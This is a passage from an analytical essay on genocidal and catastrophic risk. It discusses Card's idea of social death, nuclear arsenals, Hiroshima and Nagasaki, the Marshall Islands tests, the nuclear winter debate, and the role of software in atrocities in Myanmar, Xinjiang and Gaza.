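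She also says, more helpfully, that some of our vital interests reach across generations and can outlive us. A weaver in the valley who has taught her daughter the old patterns wants them to continue. When a man in the port dies, 39.6 million others still speak his language and sing his songs. The weaver loses both her life and everything she hoped would outlast her. On this account, each death in the valley is a greater loss than it would otherwise be, though nobody can say by how much.

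*Social death and the loss of a 'world'* (2017) provides some evidence from survivors. It draws on in-depth interviews with people from Darfur and the Nuba Mountains in Sudan, and finds that Card's concept helps explain the depth and character of what they suffered. But the interviewees were living in the United States and Britain, and exile can also cut people off from everything they know. In *Genocide is social death* (2012), Card herself lists banishment, slavery and illness among the causes of social death. A researcher would also need to interview refugees from other kinds of war to separate the effects of genocide from those of exile.

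In *War Rape, Natality and Genocide*, Schott (2011) finds both strengths and limits in the idea of social death. She argues that the central harm of genocide is an attack on what Hannah Arendt called natality, the human capacity to begin something new that comes with being born. Schott connects this attack with rape and forced pregnancy in war.

Card's account also falls between the outcome and intent readings. She counts mass murders and other measures as genocidal if the destruction of a group is part of their aim or a reasonably foreseeable consequence, and she thinks every evil involves culpable wrongdoing. Sending loggers among an isolated people would count as genocidal even if the managers wished nobody dead. The comet would not count, and neither would Manx parents speaking English to their children. Whether the laboratory accident counted would depend on how careless the staff had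 been and what they could have foreseen.

The position can be applied very broadly. *Feminist Perspectives on Global Warming, Genocide, and Card's Theory of Evil* (2009) applies it to Alaskan villages whose residents must move because of erosion, melting sea ice and rising water. It argues that a failure to help them keep their distinct cultural identities "can be thought of as genocidal". This would hold even if nobody died or wanted the villages gone. Readers who think this goes too far can keep the law's narrow meaning of destruction, but that meaning excludes some of the losses whose inclusion made Card's account appealing.

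### Is the middle category needed?

If we drop the genocidal category and measure catastrophe by deaths, any ethnic group except the Han Chinese could die out without it counting as a catastrophe, because no other group makes up a tenth of humanity, the threshold Grey and Segerie use. The six million Jews whom the Nazis and their collaborators murdered were about 0.26% of the world's population at the time. On the same scale, the valley would be classed with individual and local risks such as car crashes and regional power cuts.

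Chin's "several million" is a much lower threshold, but it would still exclude the killing of an entire people if they numbered fewer than that. By deaths alone, the massacre in the valley would reach only "severe", the second-highest level in the expert survey, which runs up to a million deaths. But the survey had ten areas of harm, and an expert might have rated the massacre higher under human and civil rights.

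People who set priorities with such a scale may never ask who would die. A risk of 3,000 deaths spread over a continent would get the same attention as a risk to all 3,000 members of one people, although only the second could end a language and everything its speakers meant to pass on. Some frameworks do cover harm to groups. *AI Harmonics* (2025) lists groups among those an AI system can harm, alongside individuals, organisations, society and the environment, and gives each group of stakeholders its own severity value.

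A critic can answer that this makes a separate category unnecessary. Analysts could record the number of deaths, the group affected and whether anyone intended the harm, as Chin already does with intent. They could then easily find a risk that is deliberate, small in numbers and aimed at an entire people without giving it a special name. The critic can add that there is no agreed list of peoples. If linguists decided that the valley's language was a dialect of a larger one, the massacre might no longer count as the end of a linguistic group, even though the same people had been killed. Similar borderline cases arise for communities. Clear cases remain clear, but the borderline ones make it risky to base a strict rule on the classification.

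The three-part scheme itself creates the most awkward redundancy. Because catastrophe is defined by the end of a community, the massacre in the valley is already catastrophic. If every catastrophic risk is unacceptable, also calling this one genocidal changes nothing, and the genocidal category makes a difference only for scattered groups such as the 6,000 families.

The genocidal category has a larger role if a risk to a people deserves a stricter rule than a risk to a town. Imagine two dams, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of failing in any year and each above 3,000 people. One is above an ordinary town, and the other is above the only home of an entire people. Someone who would permit the first dam but forbid the second needs the genocidal category, while someone who would give the same answer for both almost never needs it.

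## Nuclear weapons measured against the three thresholds

Nuclear weapons could destroy a town, and perhaps a people or all of humanity, so writers on extreme risks often use them as the standard of comparison. Evidence of what the weapons do to communities comes from two Japanese cities and several Pacific atolls. Nobody has fought the kind of war that might threaten everyone, so estimates of that danger come from computer models.

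### The arsenals in 2026

*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda 2026), a chapter in the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) yearbook, estimates that nine states had 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026. About 9,745 of these were in military stockpiles for potential use, and most of the rest were old warheads waiting to be dismantled. Between 2,100 and 2,200 were on high alert on ballistic missiles, nearly all of them Russian or American. SIPRI (2026) gives the figures by country.

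| Country | Deployed | Military stockpile, including deployed | Total, including retired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 4,400 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 3,700 | 5,042 |
| China | 34 | 620 | 620 |
| France | 280 | 290 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 225 | 225 |
| India | 12 | 190 | 190 |
| Pakistan | 0 | 170 | 170 |
| Israel | 0 | 90 | 90 |
| North Korea | 0 | 60 | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 9,745 | 12,187 |

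The world total of nuclear warheads is still falling, but only because Russia and the United States are dismantling retired ones. The number available for use rose by about 130 in a year. Kristensen and Korda warn that most nuclear states are becoming more secretive, so these estimates may become less reliable.

Engineers measure a warhead's explosive power, or yield, in kilotons, each equal to 1,000 tonnes of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, and many warheads today have 100 or more. Damage grows more slowly than yield. A rule of thumb for blast is:

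area destroyed ∝ yield^(2/3)

A 100-kiloton warhead has about seven times the yield of a 15-kiloton bomb but destroys only about 3.5 times the area. The Hiroshima bomb devastated about 12 square kilometres, so the larger warhead would devastate about 42, and fire could add to that.

### Hiroshima and Nagasaki

On 6 August 1945 an American aircraft dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima. Three days later another dropped a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki.

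| | Hiroshima | Nagasaki |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | about 15 kilotons | about 21 kilotons |
| People in the city | about 350,000 | about 250,000 |
| Deaths, low estimate | 70,000 | 40,000 |
| Deaths, high estimate | 140,000 | 70,000 |
| Share of people killed | 20% to 40% | 16% to 28% |
| Share of buildings destroyed | about 70% | about 35% |

The low estimates come from American investigators in the 1940s and the high ones from a mostly Japanese group of researchers in the 1970s. Choosing between them is hard because fire destroyed many records, and the registers may have missed soldiers, commuters and conscripted Korean workers in both cities. Some families also died together, leaving nobody to report them missing.

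The Nagasaki bomb was more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb but killed fewer people. It exploded over the Urakami valley, about three kilometres from the aiming point, and hills protected much of the rest of the city.

The high estimates count deaths through the end of 1945, so they include people who died of burns and radiation sickness in the months after the bombings, but not those who died later of cancer. Researchers who have followed about 90,000 survivors since 1950 attribute several hundred cancer deaths to the radiation, far fewer than died in 1945.

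Hiroshima began to recover almost at once. The local branch of the Bank of Japan reopened after two days, and trams ran on part of the network after three. But a count in November found only about 137,000 people in the city, roughly 60% fewer than in August, because so many had died or left. Many of those who had left came back. Hiroshima passed its pre-war population in the late 1950s and now has about 1.2 million inhabitants. Nagasaki had regained its wartime population by the early 1950s.

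Whether the bomb overturned Hiroshima depends partly on how we treat outside help. The mayor was dead, about nine in ten doctors were dead or injured, and army units from the harbour district organised much of the relief, so the survivors could hardly have run the city alone. Florence, by contrast, kept its own government going through the plague. In the rest of Japan, though, trains still ran and farmers still grew rice, and a national government later paid for much of Hiroshima's rebuilding. It seems fairest to say that the bomb overturned Hiroshima and that the country around it made the recovery possible. Someone who thinks a community has ended only if it never comes back will disagree.

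Nakajima, a crowded district of shops and homes almost directly below the explosion, is a much clearer case. About 4,400 people lived there. Nearly everyone at home that morning died, and the city later built its Peace Memorial Park over the ruins instead of rebuilding the streets. So a single bomb, small by modern standards, has already crossed the first threshold by ending a community. In a large nuclear war, ruined cities might also have no intact country around them to send help.

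### A people within reach of a few warheads

An attacker can destroy a people only by reaching most of its members, or enough of them that the others cannot carry on as a group. For a single attack, the arithmetic is simple:

share of the group killed = share living in the target area × share of those who die

Iceland has about 390,000 inhabitants, and nearly two-thirds of them live in and around Reykjavík. If a few warheads killed half the people in that area, about a third of the country's population would be dead. The survivors would also lose their main hospital, their largest university and most of their publishers. Icelanders might still survive as a people, but a single explosion could wipe out a people who all lived on one small island.

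The attacker's purpose does not affect this arithmetic, but the legal definition of genocide depends on it. One attacker might bomb Reykjavík to wipe out the Icelanders. A second might bomb it to force a surrender, and stop as soon as the government gave in. A third might strike only the airfield at Keflavík, about 40 kilometres away, where NATO aircraft operate, and the wind might carry fallout over the capital. Only the first attacker has the specific intent that genocide requires, though bombing a city to force a surrender is also a grave crime. On the outcome reading, all three attacks carry a genocidal risk if they could kill enough Icelanders.

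Something close to the Keflavík case happened at Nagasaki. The Urakami valley was the centre of Japanese Catholicism, and its families had kept their faith in secret through more than two centuries of persecution. The bomb killed about 8,500 of the valley's 12,000 Catholics, or roughly 8% of the little more than 100,000 Catholics in Japan at the time. By comparison, the killers at Srebrenica murdered about 0.5% of Bosnia's Muslims.

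Yet the bombing of Nagasaki, unlike the Srebrenica massacre, was clearly not genocide against the city's Catholics. The bomber's crew had flown to Kokura first and turned to Nagasaki only because smoke and cloud hid their target. The case is arguable on the outcome reading, because the dead were a substantial part of the group, in numbers and in symbolic importance, but the remaining Catholics carried on and had rebuilt their cathedral by 1959.

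### The World Court on genocide and legality

In 1994 the UN General Assembly asked the International Court of Justice whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The Court gave a non-binding advisory opinion on 8 July 1996.

Some states had argued that nuclear weapons could be instruments of genocide. They said that the effects of these weapons are well known, so a judge could infer an intention to destroy a group from the decision to use one. The Court did not accept this as a general rule. It said that the prohibition of genocide would apply only if the user had the required intent "towards a group as such", and that judges could decide this only from the circumstances of each case.

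Judge Christopher Weeramantry thought this treatment inadequate, and argued in his dissent that a weapon able to wipe out hundreds of thousands or millions of people necessarily targets, in whole or in part, the national group of the state under attack. This is persuasive for an attack on every city in a country, since it is hard to see what else the attacker could intend, but less so for one warhead on a naval base. The later Krstić judgment also counts against it, because the judges distinguished knowing that a group will be destroyed from intending to destroy it. Weeramantry's argument concerns national groups, which the three-part scheme does not cover as such.

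On legality in general, the judges found no rule that specifically authorises nuclear weapons and, by eleven votes to three, no comprehensive rule that prohibits them as such. The Court also held that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict, but that it could not say whether this was so in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. The judges split seven to seven on this passage, and the President's casting vote decided it. Three of the seven who voted against it, including Weeramantry and Shahabuddeen, did so because they thought such weapons were always unlawful. Shahabuddeen later dissented in the Krstić appeal.

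The Court thus left open whether a state that faces its own destruction may use a weapon that could destroy another people.

### The Marshall Islands

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States carried out 67 nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands, a chain of atolls in the central Pacific. Their combined yield was about 108,000 kilotons, roughly 7,200 times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

In early 1946 the American military governor asked the 167 people of Bikini Atoll to leave for the good of mankind. The navy moved them to Rongerik, a smaller atoll where they nearly starved, and in 1948 to Kili, an island with no lagoon to fish in. Some families returned to Bikini in the 1970s. In 1978 American officials removed them again, after doctors found rising levels of radioactive caesium in their bodies. Bikini has had no permanent community since.

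The worst test was Bravo, on 1 March 1954. It released 15,000 kilotons, about two and a half times what its designers expected. Radioactive ash fell on Rongelap, an inhabited atoll more than 100 kilometres to the east, and children played in it. American ships evacuated the islanders about two days later. They returned in 1957 but left again in 1985 because they feared for their health. Most of those who had been under ten when the ash fell later developed thyroid tumours or other thyroid disease. Lijon Eknilang, who had been a child on Rongelap, told the International Court of Justice in 1995 that she had had seven miscarriages. Scientists at the US National Cancer Institute later estimated that the fallout from all the tests would cause about 170 extra cancers among roughly 25,000 Marshallese.

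The tests were a catastrophe for Bikini in the community-based sense. Forced departure and contamination emptied the atoll, as they did Pripyat, and no explosion killed any of the islanders. The Marshallese as a whole survived and are far more numerous today than in 1946, so the tests did not destroy them as a people on the outcome reading.

The nuclear tests in the Marshall Islands do not amount to genocide on the intent reading either, at least on the evidence so far. American planners wanted a remote place to test bombs. Some islanders believe that officials deliberately exposed them to radiation to study its effects, which the United States has denied. Doctors began studying the islanders within days, without their informed consent. But deliberately exposing them for research would still have been a different crime, because the aim would have been to learn about radiation rather than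 to destroy the Marshallese as a people.

The planners' choice of a site with few people nearby is more disturbing. It meant that one mistake could kill a large share of the Marshallese, a people of some 10,000 or 15,000, whereas no test in Nevada could have posed that risk to Americans as a people. Bravo was such a mistake, and the Marshallese survived as a people partly because of the wind and the distances between their atolls. Anyone who counts only expected deaths will still find the choice sensible, because a mistake near a small population kills fewer people than one near a large population.

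Whether nuclear weapons cross the second threshold therefore depends on the target and on which reading of the threshold is used. A single warhead poses little genocidal risk to a large, widely spread people on either reading. It poses a serious risk to a small, concentrated people on the outcome reading, and also on the intent reading if somebody wants to destroy that people.

### How nuclear winter would work

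Nuclear explosions alone could not kill everyone. If all 9,745 usable warheads had a yield of 100 kilotons and the areas they destroyed never overlapped, the blasts would devastate about 410,000 square kilometres, less than 0.3% of the world's land. The death toll would be enormous because most people live on a small part of the world's land, but billions would be far from any explosion. The main danger to them would be smoke from burning cities.

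In the early 1980s, scientists including the astronomer Carl Sagan warned that this smoke could darken and cool the whole planet, and called the result nuclear winter. They foresaw twilight at noon and freezing temperatures in summer (Ross, 2025, *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*). Later studies that decade moderated the most extreme forecasts but still predicted catastrophic cooling after a war between the superpowers. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a committee report requested by Congress, reviews the subject again and traces the chain of causes.

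The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion ignites materials kilometres away. The blast wave then can blow out some of these flames, but it also breaks buildings open and leaves smouldering rubble that starts new fires. Where enough fuel lies close together, the separate fires may merge into a firestorm, in which one powerful column of hot air rises from the centre. A firestorm formed at Hiroshima but not at Nagasaki. Where fuel is sparser, the fire tends to advance as a line driven by the wind.

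The fires produce soot, also called black carbon. Its amount depends on four quantities:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit of area × share of the fuel that burns × soot per unit of burned fuel

Suppose 100 bombs each burn all the fuel in 12 square kilometres, and 2% of that fuel becomes soot. The fires produce about 3.8 million tonnes of soot if there are 160 kilograms of fuel per square metre, and 240,000 tonnes if there are 10 kilograms.

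The height the soot reaches matters even more. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain and settling remove most particles within days or weeks. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain, and its air mixes slowly because it gets warmer with height, so soot can stay there for years. Sunlight also heats the dark particles and the air around them, which lifts them higher. This happened to smoke from forest fires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020, which rose into the stratosphere, spread around the world and remained for months. But those fires put only 6,000 to 20,000 tonnes of soot there, hundreds of times less than the smallest nuclear war in the main models would.

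Soot in the stratosphere blocks sunlight from reaching the ground. The land cools quickly and the oceans more slowly, so less water evaporates and rainfall declines. Joshua Coupe, who led a simulation of an all-out war between the United States and Russia, told Eos, a magazine on Earth and space science, that temperatures fell to nearly 10°C below normal after two or three years. During the last ice age, the world was about 5°C cooler than now. In the simulation, sunlight at the surface fell by about 75% and global rainfall by about 58%.

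### From soot to famine

Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, has led much of the modern research on nuclear winter. In 2022, members of his group and colleagues elsewhere published estimates of the resulting famine. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, starting in mid-May, and used the simulated weather to model crops and fisheries. They then calculated how many people each country could feed in the second year, once stored food had run out. The first five rows of the table describe wars between India and Pakistan. The last describes a war between Russia and the United States and its allies, with attacks on China as well.

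| Soot, million tonnes | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years | Share of population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.43 billion | 21% |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.08 billion | 31% |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.51 billion | 37% |
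| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.34 billion | 80% |

The shares refer to the 6.7 billion people who lived in the modelled countries in 2010. In the smallest war, calories from the main crops fell by an average of 7% over five years, a larger shortfall than any since records began in 1961. In the largest war, they fell by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fishing could not make up the difference, because wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

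People far from the fighting would suffer most from the cold. In the war with 27 million tonnes of soot, calories from crops and fish fell by 30% to 86% in nuclear-armed countries further north, such as China, Russia and the United States, but by less than 10% in India and Pakistan. Countries that depend on imported food would also starve if exporters stopped selling. On the outcome reading, a war in South Asia could therefore pose a genocidal risk to small peoples on other continents whom neither government had considered.

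These numbers depend heavily on what people do. The modellers assumed that all international food trade stops, that people eat half the grain they now feed to animals, and that each country feeds as many of its people as it can and gives the rest nothing. Under those assumptions, 47 million tonnes of soot could starve 2.5 billion people. The modellers also calculated a best case, in which people eat all the crops normally fed to livestock, waste no food at home and share food equally across the world. In that case, there would in principle be enough food for everyone even with the same amount of soot.

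Perfect sharing is very unlikely, since hundreds of millions of people already go hungry even though the world has plenty of food. But the model left out adaptations that survivors would surely try, such as hardier crops, greenhouses and seaweed. Other researchers have modelled continued trade with rapid, large-scale adaptation, and concluded that it might prevent many, perhaps all, of the famine deaths. The model also left out factors that would make matters worse, including shortages of fuel and fertiliser, radioactive contamination, and stronger ultraviolet light after damage to the ozone layer. With 150 million tonnes of soot, even the best case would leave far too little food.

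### The dispute over the fires

All of this assumes that the soot reaches the stratosphere. In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, tested this assumption for the smallest war in the table. They simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, then ran a global climate model. The simulated fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the usual figure of 5 million. But the vast majority never rose above about 12 kilometres, so the weather soon removed it. They found no nuclear winter in any simulation. The effects on temperature were small, lasted at most five years, and were concentrated in the far north.

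However, when the Los Alamos researchers simulated 5 million tonnes of soot placed directly in the upper troposphere, their climate model gave results similar to those of earlier studies. The two sides therefore largely agree on how soot at that altitude would affect the climate. *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (2020) attributes their opposite conclusions to the source of the soot and the kind of fire.

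Robock and his colleagues replied that Reisner's team had based its fuel on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a crowded South Asian city. They also said the team had used winds too strong for a firestorm, simulated only 40 minutes of the fire, and left out the heat that water vapour releases when it condenses into cloud, which helps lift smoke.

The Los Alamos researchers answered in their *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019) that they had now run simulations with a range of fuel loads. They said that their simulated wind at ground level was 2.4 metres per second, below the threshold for a firestorm, and that the early part of a fire produces most of the soot that can rise high enough to matter. They agreed that the heat from condensation needed more research and that their simulation had not produced a firestorm, but argued that firestorms are unlikely in the dense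 centres of Indian and Pakistani cities, where most buildings are concrete.

They also pointed out that they had assumed that all the burned fuel became soot, although real fires convert only a small part of it. This overestimates the amount of soot, but it does not resolve the objection about height. Heat carries the soot up, and a fire with little fuel gives off little heat, however much soot the modeller assigns to it.

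The most useful evidence comes from *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman, Lundquist and colleagues, 2020), a study from another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore. It simulated the same war of 100 bombs with different amounts of fuel. When the fires burned 10 kilograms per square metre, the soot soon left the lower atmosphere and had no effect on the global climate. When they burned 160 kilograms per square metre and behaved like the great urban firestorms of the past, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. If this is right, both camps could be correct about the fires they modelled, and the open question is what would burn in Karachi or Delhi.

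Ross explains the dispute largely by where the scientists work. Researchers at universities and civilian agencies tend to find severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories tend to doubt it. He thinks the laboratories have an interest in the outcome, because a country that would starve after a successful first strike has less use for first-strike weapons. He also complains that their scientists do not work with their civilian colleagues. These are reasons to check the laboratories' work carefully, but not to reject it, and Ross himself says criticism of the civilian studies is not always dubious. Weapons scientists at Livermore found that a regional war could cool the planet if the cities had enough fuel, which does not fit his division very well.

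The National Academies' committee did not take sides, ran no models of its own, and did not connect any particular war to a particular outcome. It found that uncertainty accumulates at every step from the explosions to the harvests, and is greatest about the fires and how societies would respond. Nobody has good data on how much fuel modern cities contain, how rubble burns, or how much of the soot would be washed out by rain as it rose. The committee therefore recommended that several groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. A United Nations panel on the effects of nuclear war expects to report in 2027.

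The committee also questioned the size of the wars in earlier research. It thought the warring states would probably use about half their weapons, and its own largest scenario has 2,000 warheads, roughly half of those now deployed. The war that produces 150 million tonnes of soot uses 4,400, more than all the deployed warheads in the world, so the United States and Russia would have to bring many out of storage and deliver them while under attack. But using half the warheads would not necessarily produce half the soot, because attacks on cities could start more large fires than attacks on missile silos in empty country.

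Averaging the disagreeing models would be a mistake. As a reader's comment on the online essay *A non-alarmist model of nuclear winter* explains, the Los Alamos simulation had no firestorm and the others did, so the average describes a fire that nobody expects. The commenter suggests estimating how many explosions would cause firestorms, and thinks about 100 firestorms might be enough for a serious nuclear winter. The method is sound, but the number is one person's reading of the models.

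### Would anyone survive?

In the worst case in the Rutgers table, a nuclear war could kill more than four-fifths of humanity without coming close to causing extinction. If the 5.34 billion people without food die in addition to the 360 million killed directly, about 1 billion of the original 6.7 billion remain, as many as lived on Earth around 1800. Australia could still grow enough wheat to feed its people, and New Zealand would suffer less than most countries, though both would probably receive large numbers of refugees.

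*How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?* (Vold and Harris, 2021) reports that experts consider human extinction from nuclear war relatively unlikely, partly because the explosions could not reach everyone. Extinction would have to come indirectly, over years, as land became uninhabitable and food and other essentials ran short. RAND researchers came to a similar view in a 2025 report on AI and extinction.

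| Who made the estimate | Catastrophe from nuclear war | Extinction or existential catastrophe from nuclear war |
|---|---|---|
| Participants at a 2008 conference in Oxford, by 2100 | 10% for at least a billion deaths | 1% for extinction |
| Ord, in *The Precipice*, over the next century | – | About 0.1% for existential catastrophe |
| Nuclear specialists in a 2022 forecasting tournament, by 2100 | 8% for the death of a tenth of humanity | 0.55% for extinction |
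| Experienced forecasters in the same tournament, by 2100 | 4% for the death of a tenth of humanity | 0.07% for extinction |

All the figures are medians except Ord's, which also includes unrecoverable collapse. The figures are only opinions, since there is no record of nuclear wars to check them against. But each group thinks a catastrophe is at least ten times more likely than extinction, so they think some people would probably survive even a nuclear war that killed a tenth of humanity.

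The National Academies' review excluded radioactive fallout, and most models cover only the effects on climate and food. They leave out the combined effects of epidemics, further wars and the loss of industry on the survivors. Each of these could kill many of the remaining billion. To cause extinction, though, they would have to kill everyone in every refuge, including islands and remote farming regions that no army had any reason to attack. It is hard to describe in detail how that would happen, which is a reason to estimate a low probability of extinction, but not zero.

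Nuclear war poses a higher existential risk under the wide definitions, because a billion survivors might never rebuild an industrial civilisation, or might rebuild it under a permanent tyranny. But today's arsenals do not clearly cross the existential threshold under any definition. This conclusion does not hold for every possible arsenal. The world had about 70,000 warheads in 1986. If states built that many again and aimed them at cities, a war could put far more soot into the stratosphere than any war in the Rutgers table.

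## AI systems in the persecution and killing of groups

A nuclear weapon endangers a people by destroying the place where its members live. Critics say three computer systems have each harmed a people by helping those who already had weapons and power. By their account, one system helped spread hatred of the Rohingya in Myanmar, another helped pick out Uyghurs in the Chinese region of Xinjiang, and the third helped choose which Palestinians to bomb in Gaza.

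In each case, whether the government committed genocide is a separate question from what the software contributed. Judges can find genocide proved while saying little about the software, and there can be good documentation of the software in a case that no court will ever hear.

### Facebook's ranking of posts in Myanmar

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim people of western Myanmar with their own language. On 25 August 2017, Rohingya insurgents attacked at least 30 security posts, and the army began what it called clearance operations the same day. Over the following weeks soldiers killed and raped villagers, and burned all or part of 392 villages, according to WGCU's *The U.N.'s top court rules Myanmar committed genocide against the Rohingya* (2026). More than 700,000 people fled to Bangladesh.

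For most people in Myanmar who used the internet at all, Facebook was the internet. Its software chose which posts each user saw first by predicting how that user would react to them. In simplified form:

score of a post = sum of (predicted chance of each reaction × weight of that reaction)

In 2021 the Washington Post reported from internal documents that from 2017 Facebook gave emoji reactions, such as an angry face, five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a weather forecast and a 1% chance of reacting angrily to it. The forecast scores 0.10 + 0.05 = 0.15. A rumour that Rohingya men have attacked a temple, with a 4% chance of a like and an 8% chance of an angry face, scores 0.04 + 0.40 = 0.44, so it appears higher. The software can produce this ranking without any information about the Rohingya.

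The researcher Bogdan Lungu describes the same mechanism in the Adevărul interview *Cum răspândesc algoritmii Facebook mesajele de ură*. He relies on a 2022 Amnesty International report, which concluded that Facebook had contributed substantially to the abuses and that its parent company, Meta, knew or should have known that its software was amplifying dangerous content.

In 2018, a UN fact-finding mission reported that Facebook was a useful instrument for people spreading hate, and that the company had responded slowly and ineffectively. But the mission also asked for an independent study of how far the posts had led to violence. The evidence for that connection is still the weakest part of the case against Facebook's ranking of posts. The army had pages with large followings and could have reached millions of people even through a chronological feed. The soldiers who burned the villages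 were also part of an organised operation, so it is hard to say how much of the violence depended on what they or their neighbours had read.

Meta accepted part of the criticism in November 2018, when it published an assessment it had commissioned and agreed that it had not done enough to stop people from using Facebook to incite violence. According to Reuters, the company had only two Burmese speakers reviewing posts in early 2015. It removed the page of the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing, in August 2018, a year after the killings began.

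### The Myanmar judgment of November 2026

The Gambia sued Myanmar at the International Court of Justice in 2019. On 19 November 2026 the Court ruled by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. This was the first time the Court had held a state responsible for committing the crime. It found that Myanmar had committed three of the five acts listed in the Genocide Convention: killing, causing serious bodily or mental harm, and imposing measures to prevent births.

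The judges accepted an estimate of at least 10,000 dead (Aceris Law, *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide*, 2026). That is about 1.2% of the 815,000 Rohingya who had lived in northern Rakhine State. Myanmar had argued that the number of dead was relevant to whether genocide had taken place, but the opposing lawyers said this had no basis in law (Hunt, *International Court*, 2026). The Court set no minimum number of killings. It also held that the 815,000 were a substantial part of the Rohingya by number alone, so it did not need an argument about symbolic importance like the one judges had used for Srebrenica.

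The judges found that the army had organised a coordinated Facebook network that portrayed the Rohingya as a threat, and they counted this as evidence of the army's intent. But they rejected The Gambia's separate claim that Myanmar had directly and publicly incited private people to commit genocide. According to Davar's *בית הדין הבינלאומי לצדק בהאג*, they thought some of the army's posts tried to encourage violence against the Rohingya as a group. They were not convinced that the army had written the posts with the specific intent to destroy the group, or that readers had understood them that way.

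The two findings are compatible, because a hostile post can be weak evidence by itself and still add to a strong case. The Court considered the posts together with long-standing discrimination, sexual violence, attacks on children, the destruction of villages and other factors, as Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026) sets out. Neither finding concerns the ranking software. Only states can be parties before this court, so the judges did not have to decide whether Meta was responsible for anything.

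Myanmar argued that it had been fighting insurgents. The majority held that an army can have a military aim and also intend to destroy a group, but kept the strict rule that genocidal intent must be the only reasonable inference from the evidence. The six dissenting judges thought the majority had not ruled out other explanations, such as expulsion or collective punishment. Myanmar's foreign ministry called the ruling "a great disappointment", and a presidential spokeswoman noted that it was not unanimous, according to Khaleej Times' *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling is 'not fair'* (2026).

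### The policing platform in Xinjiang

From 2017 the Chinese authorities sent perhaps a million or more Uyghurs and other Muslims in Xinjiang to camps they called vocational training centres. Police in the region used a database called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform. In 2019 Human Rights Watch and a German security firm reverse-engineered the phone app that connected officers to it. Their report is the best public evidence of how the system worked.

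The platform collected records from checkpoints, cameras, phones and police visits to homes. When something in the records looked suspicious, it sent an officer an instruction to investigate, and the officer entered the findings into the platform's app. Grounds for suspicion included using a lot of electricity, going out by the back door, having little to do with neighbours, and having WhatsApp or similar software on one's phone. Many of the app's rules were simple conditions. For example, if someone other than the registered owner was driving a car, an officer should find out why. Much of the platform did not need artificial intelligence in any strict sense, although officials advertised it as predictive.

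Leaked police documents that journalists published in November 2019 give figures for one week in June 2017. In southern Xinjiang, the platform listed 24,412 people as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of them, nearly two-thirds, to the training centres and placed another 706 in criminal detention. The Chinese embassy in London called the documents fabrications.

In August 2022 the UN human rights office concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations in Xinjiang, and that its arbitrary and discriminatory detention of Uyghurs and other Muslims might amount to crimes against humanity. The office did not find genocide. China replied that the assessment was based on disinformation and lies, that the centres had been a lawful response to terrorism, and that everyone in them had graduated by the end of 2019.

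The accusation of genocide in Xinjiang depends mostly on measures to prevent births, rather than on detention. Official statistics show that births there fell by about half between 2017 and 2019, while sterilisations rose sharply. In December 2021 the Uyghur Tribunal, a private panel in London with no legal powers, found that China had committed genocide by preventing births. It saw no evidence of mass killing. The platform's role in detention is far better documented than any role it had in preventing births, so even if the panel was right, it is uncertain how far the platform contributed to the genocide.

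The International Court of Justice will probably never decide whether China has committed genocide in Xinjiang. China accepted the Genocide Convention with a reservation to Article IX, the provision under which The Gambia sued Myanmar, and no Xinjiang case is before the Court.

### Target generation in Gaza

On 7 October 2023, Hamas and other armed groups killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took some 250 hostages. By late summer 2025, Israel's campaign in Gaza had killed more than 60,000 Palestinians, according to Gaza's health ministry, whose count does not separate fighters from civilians.

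In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham described two of the Israeli army's systems in +972 Magazine, citing six Israeli intelligence officers. Lavender scored men in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the military wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and early in the war it had flagged as many as 37,000 people. Another system, Where's Daddy?, alerted officers when a man who had been flagged entered his home, where the air force could bomb him, often with his family. A third system, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of the Israeli general staff, said in 2023 that the army used to produce about 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that with such a system it had produced 100 in a day.

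The officers said that they often spent about 20 seconds on each man Lavender marked, mainly to check that he was male, and that an internal check had found about one in ten wrongly marked. If both figures are right, one person could have reviewed all 37,000 men in about 26 eight-hour shifts, and roughly 3,700 of them had little or no connection with either group. The officers also said that in the first weeks commanders had allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths for a single junior militant. Commanders set that limit, not the software, and it may have mattered more than the software's errors.

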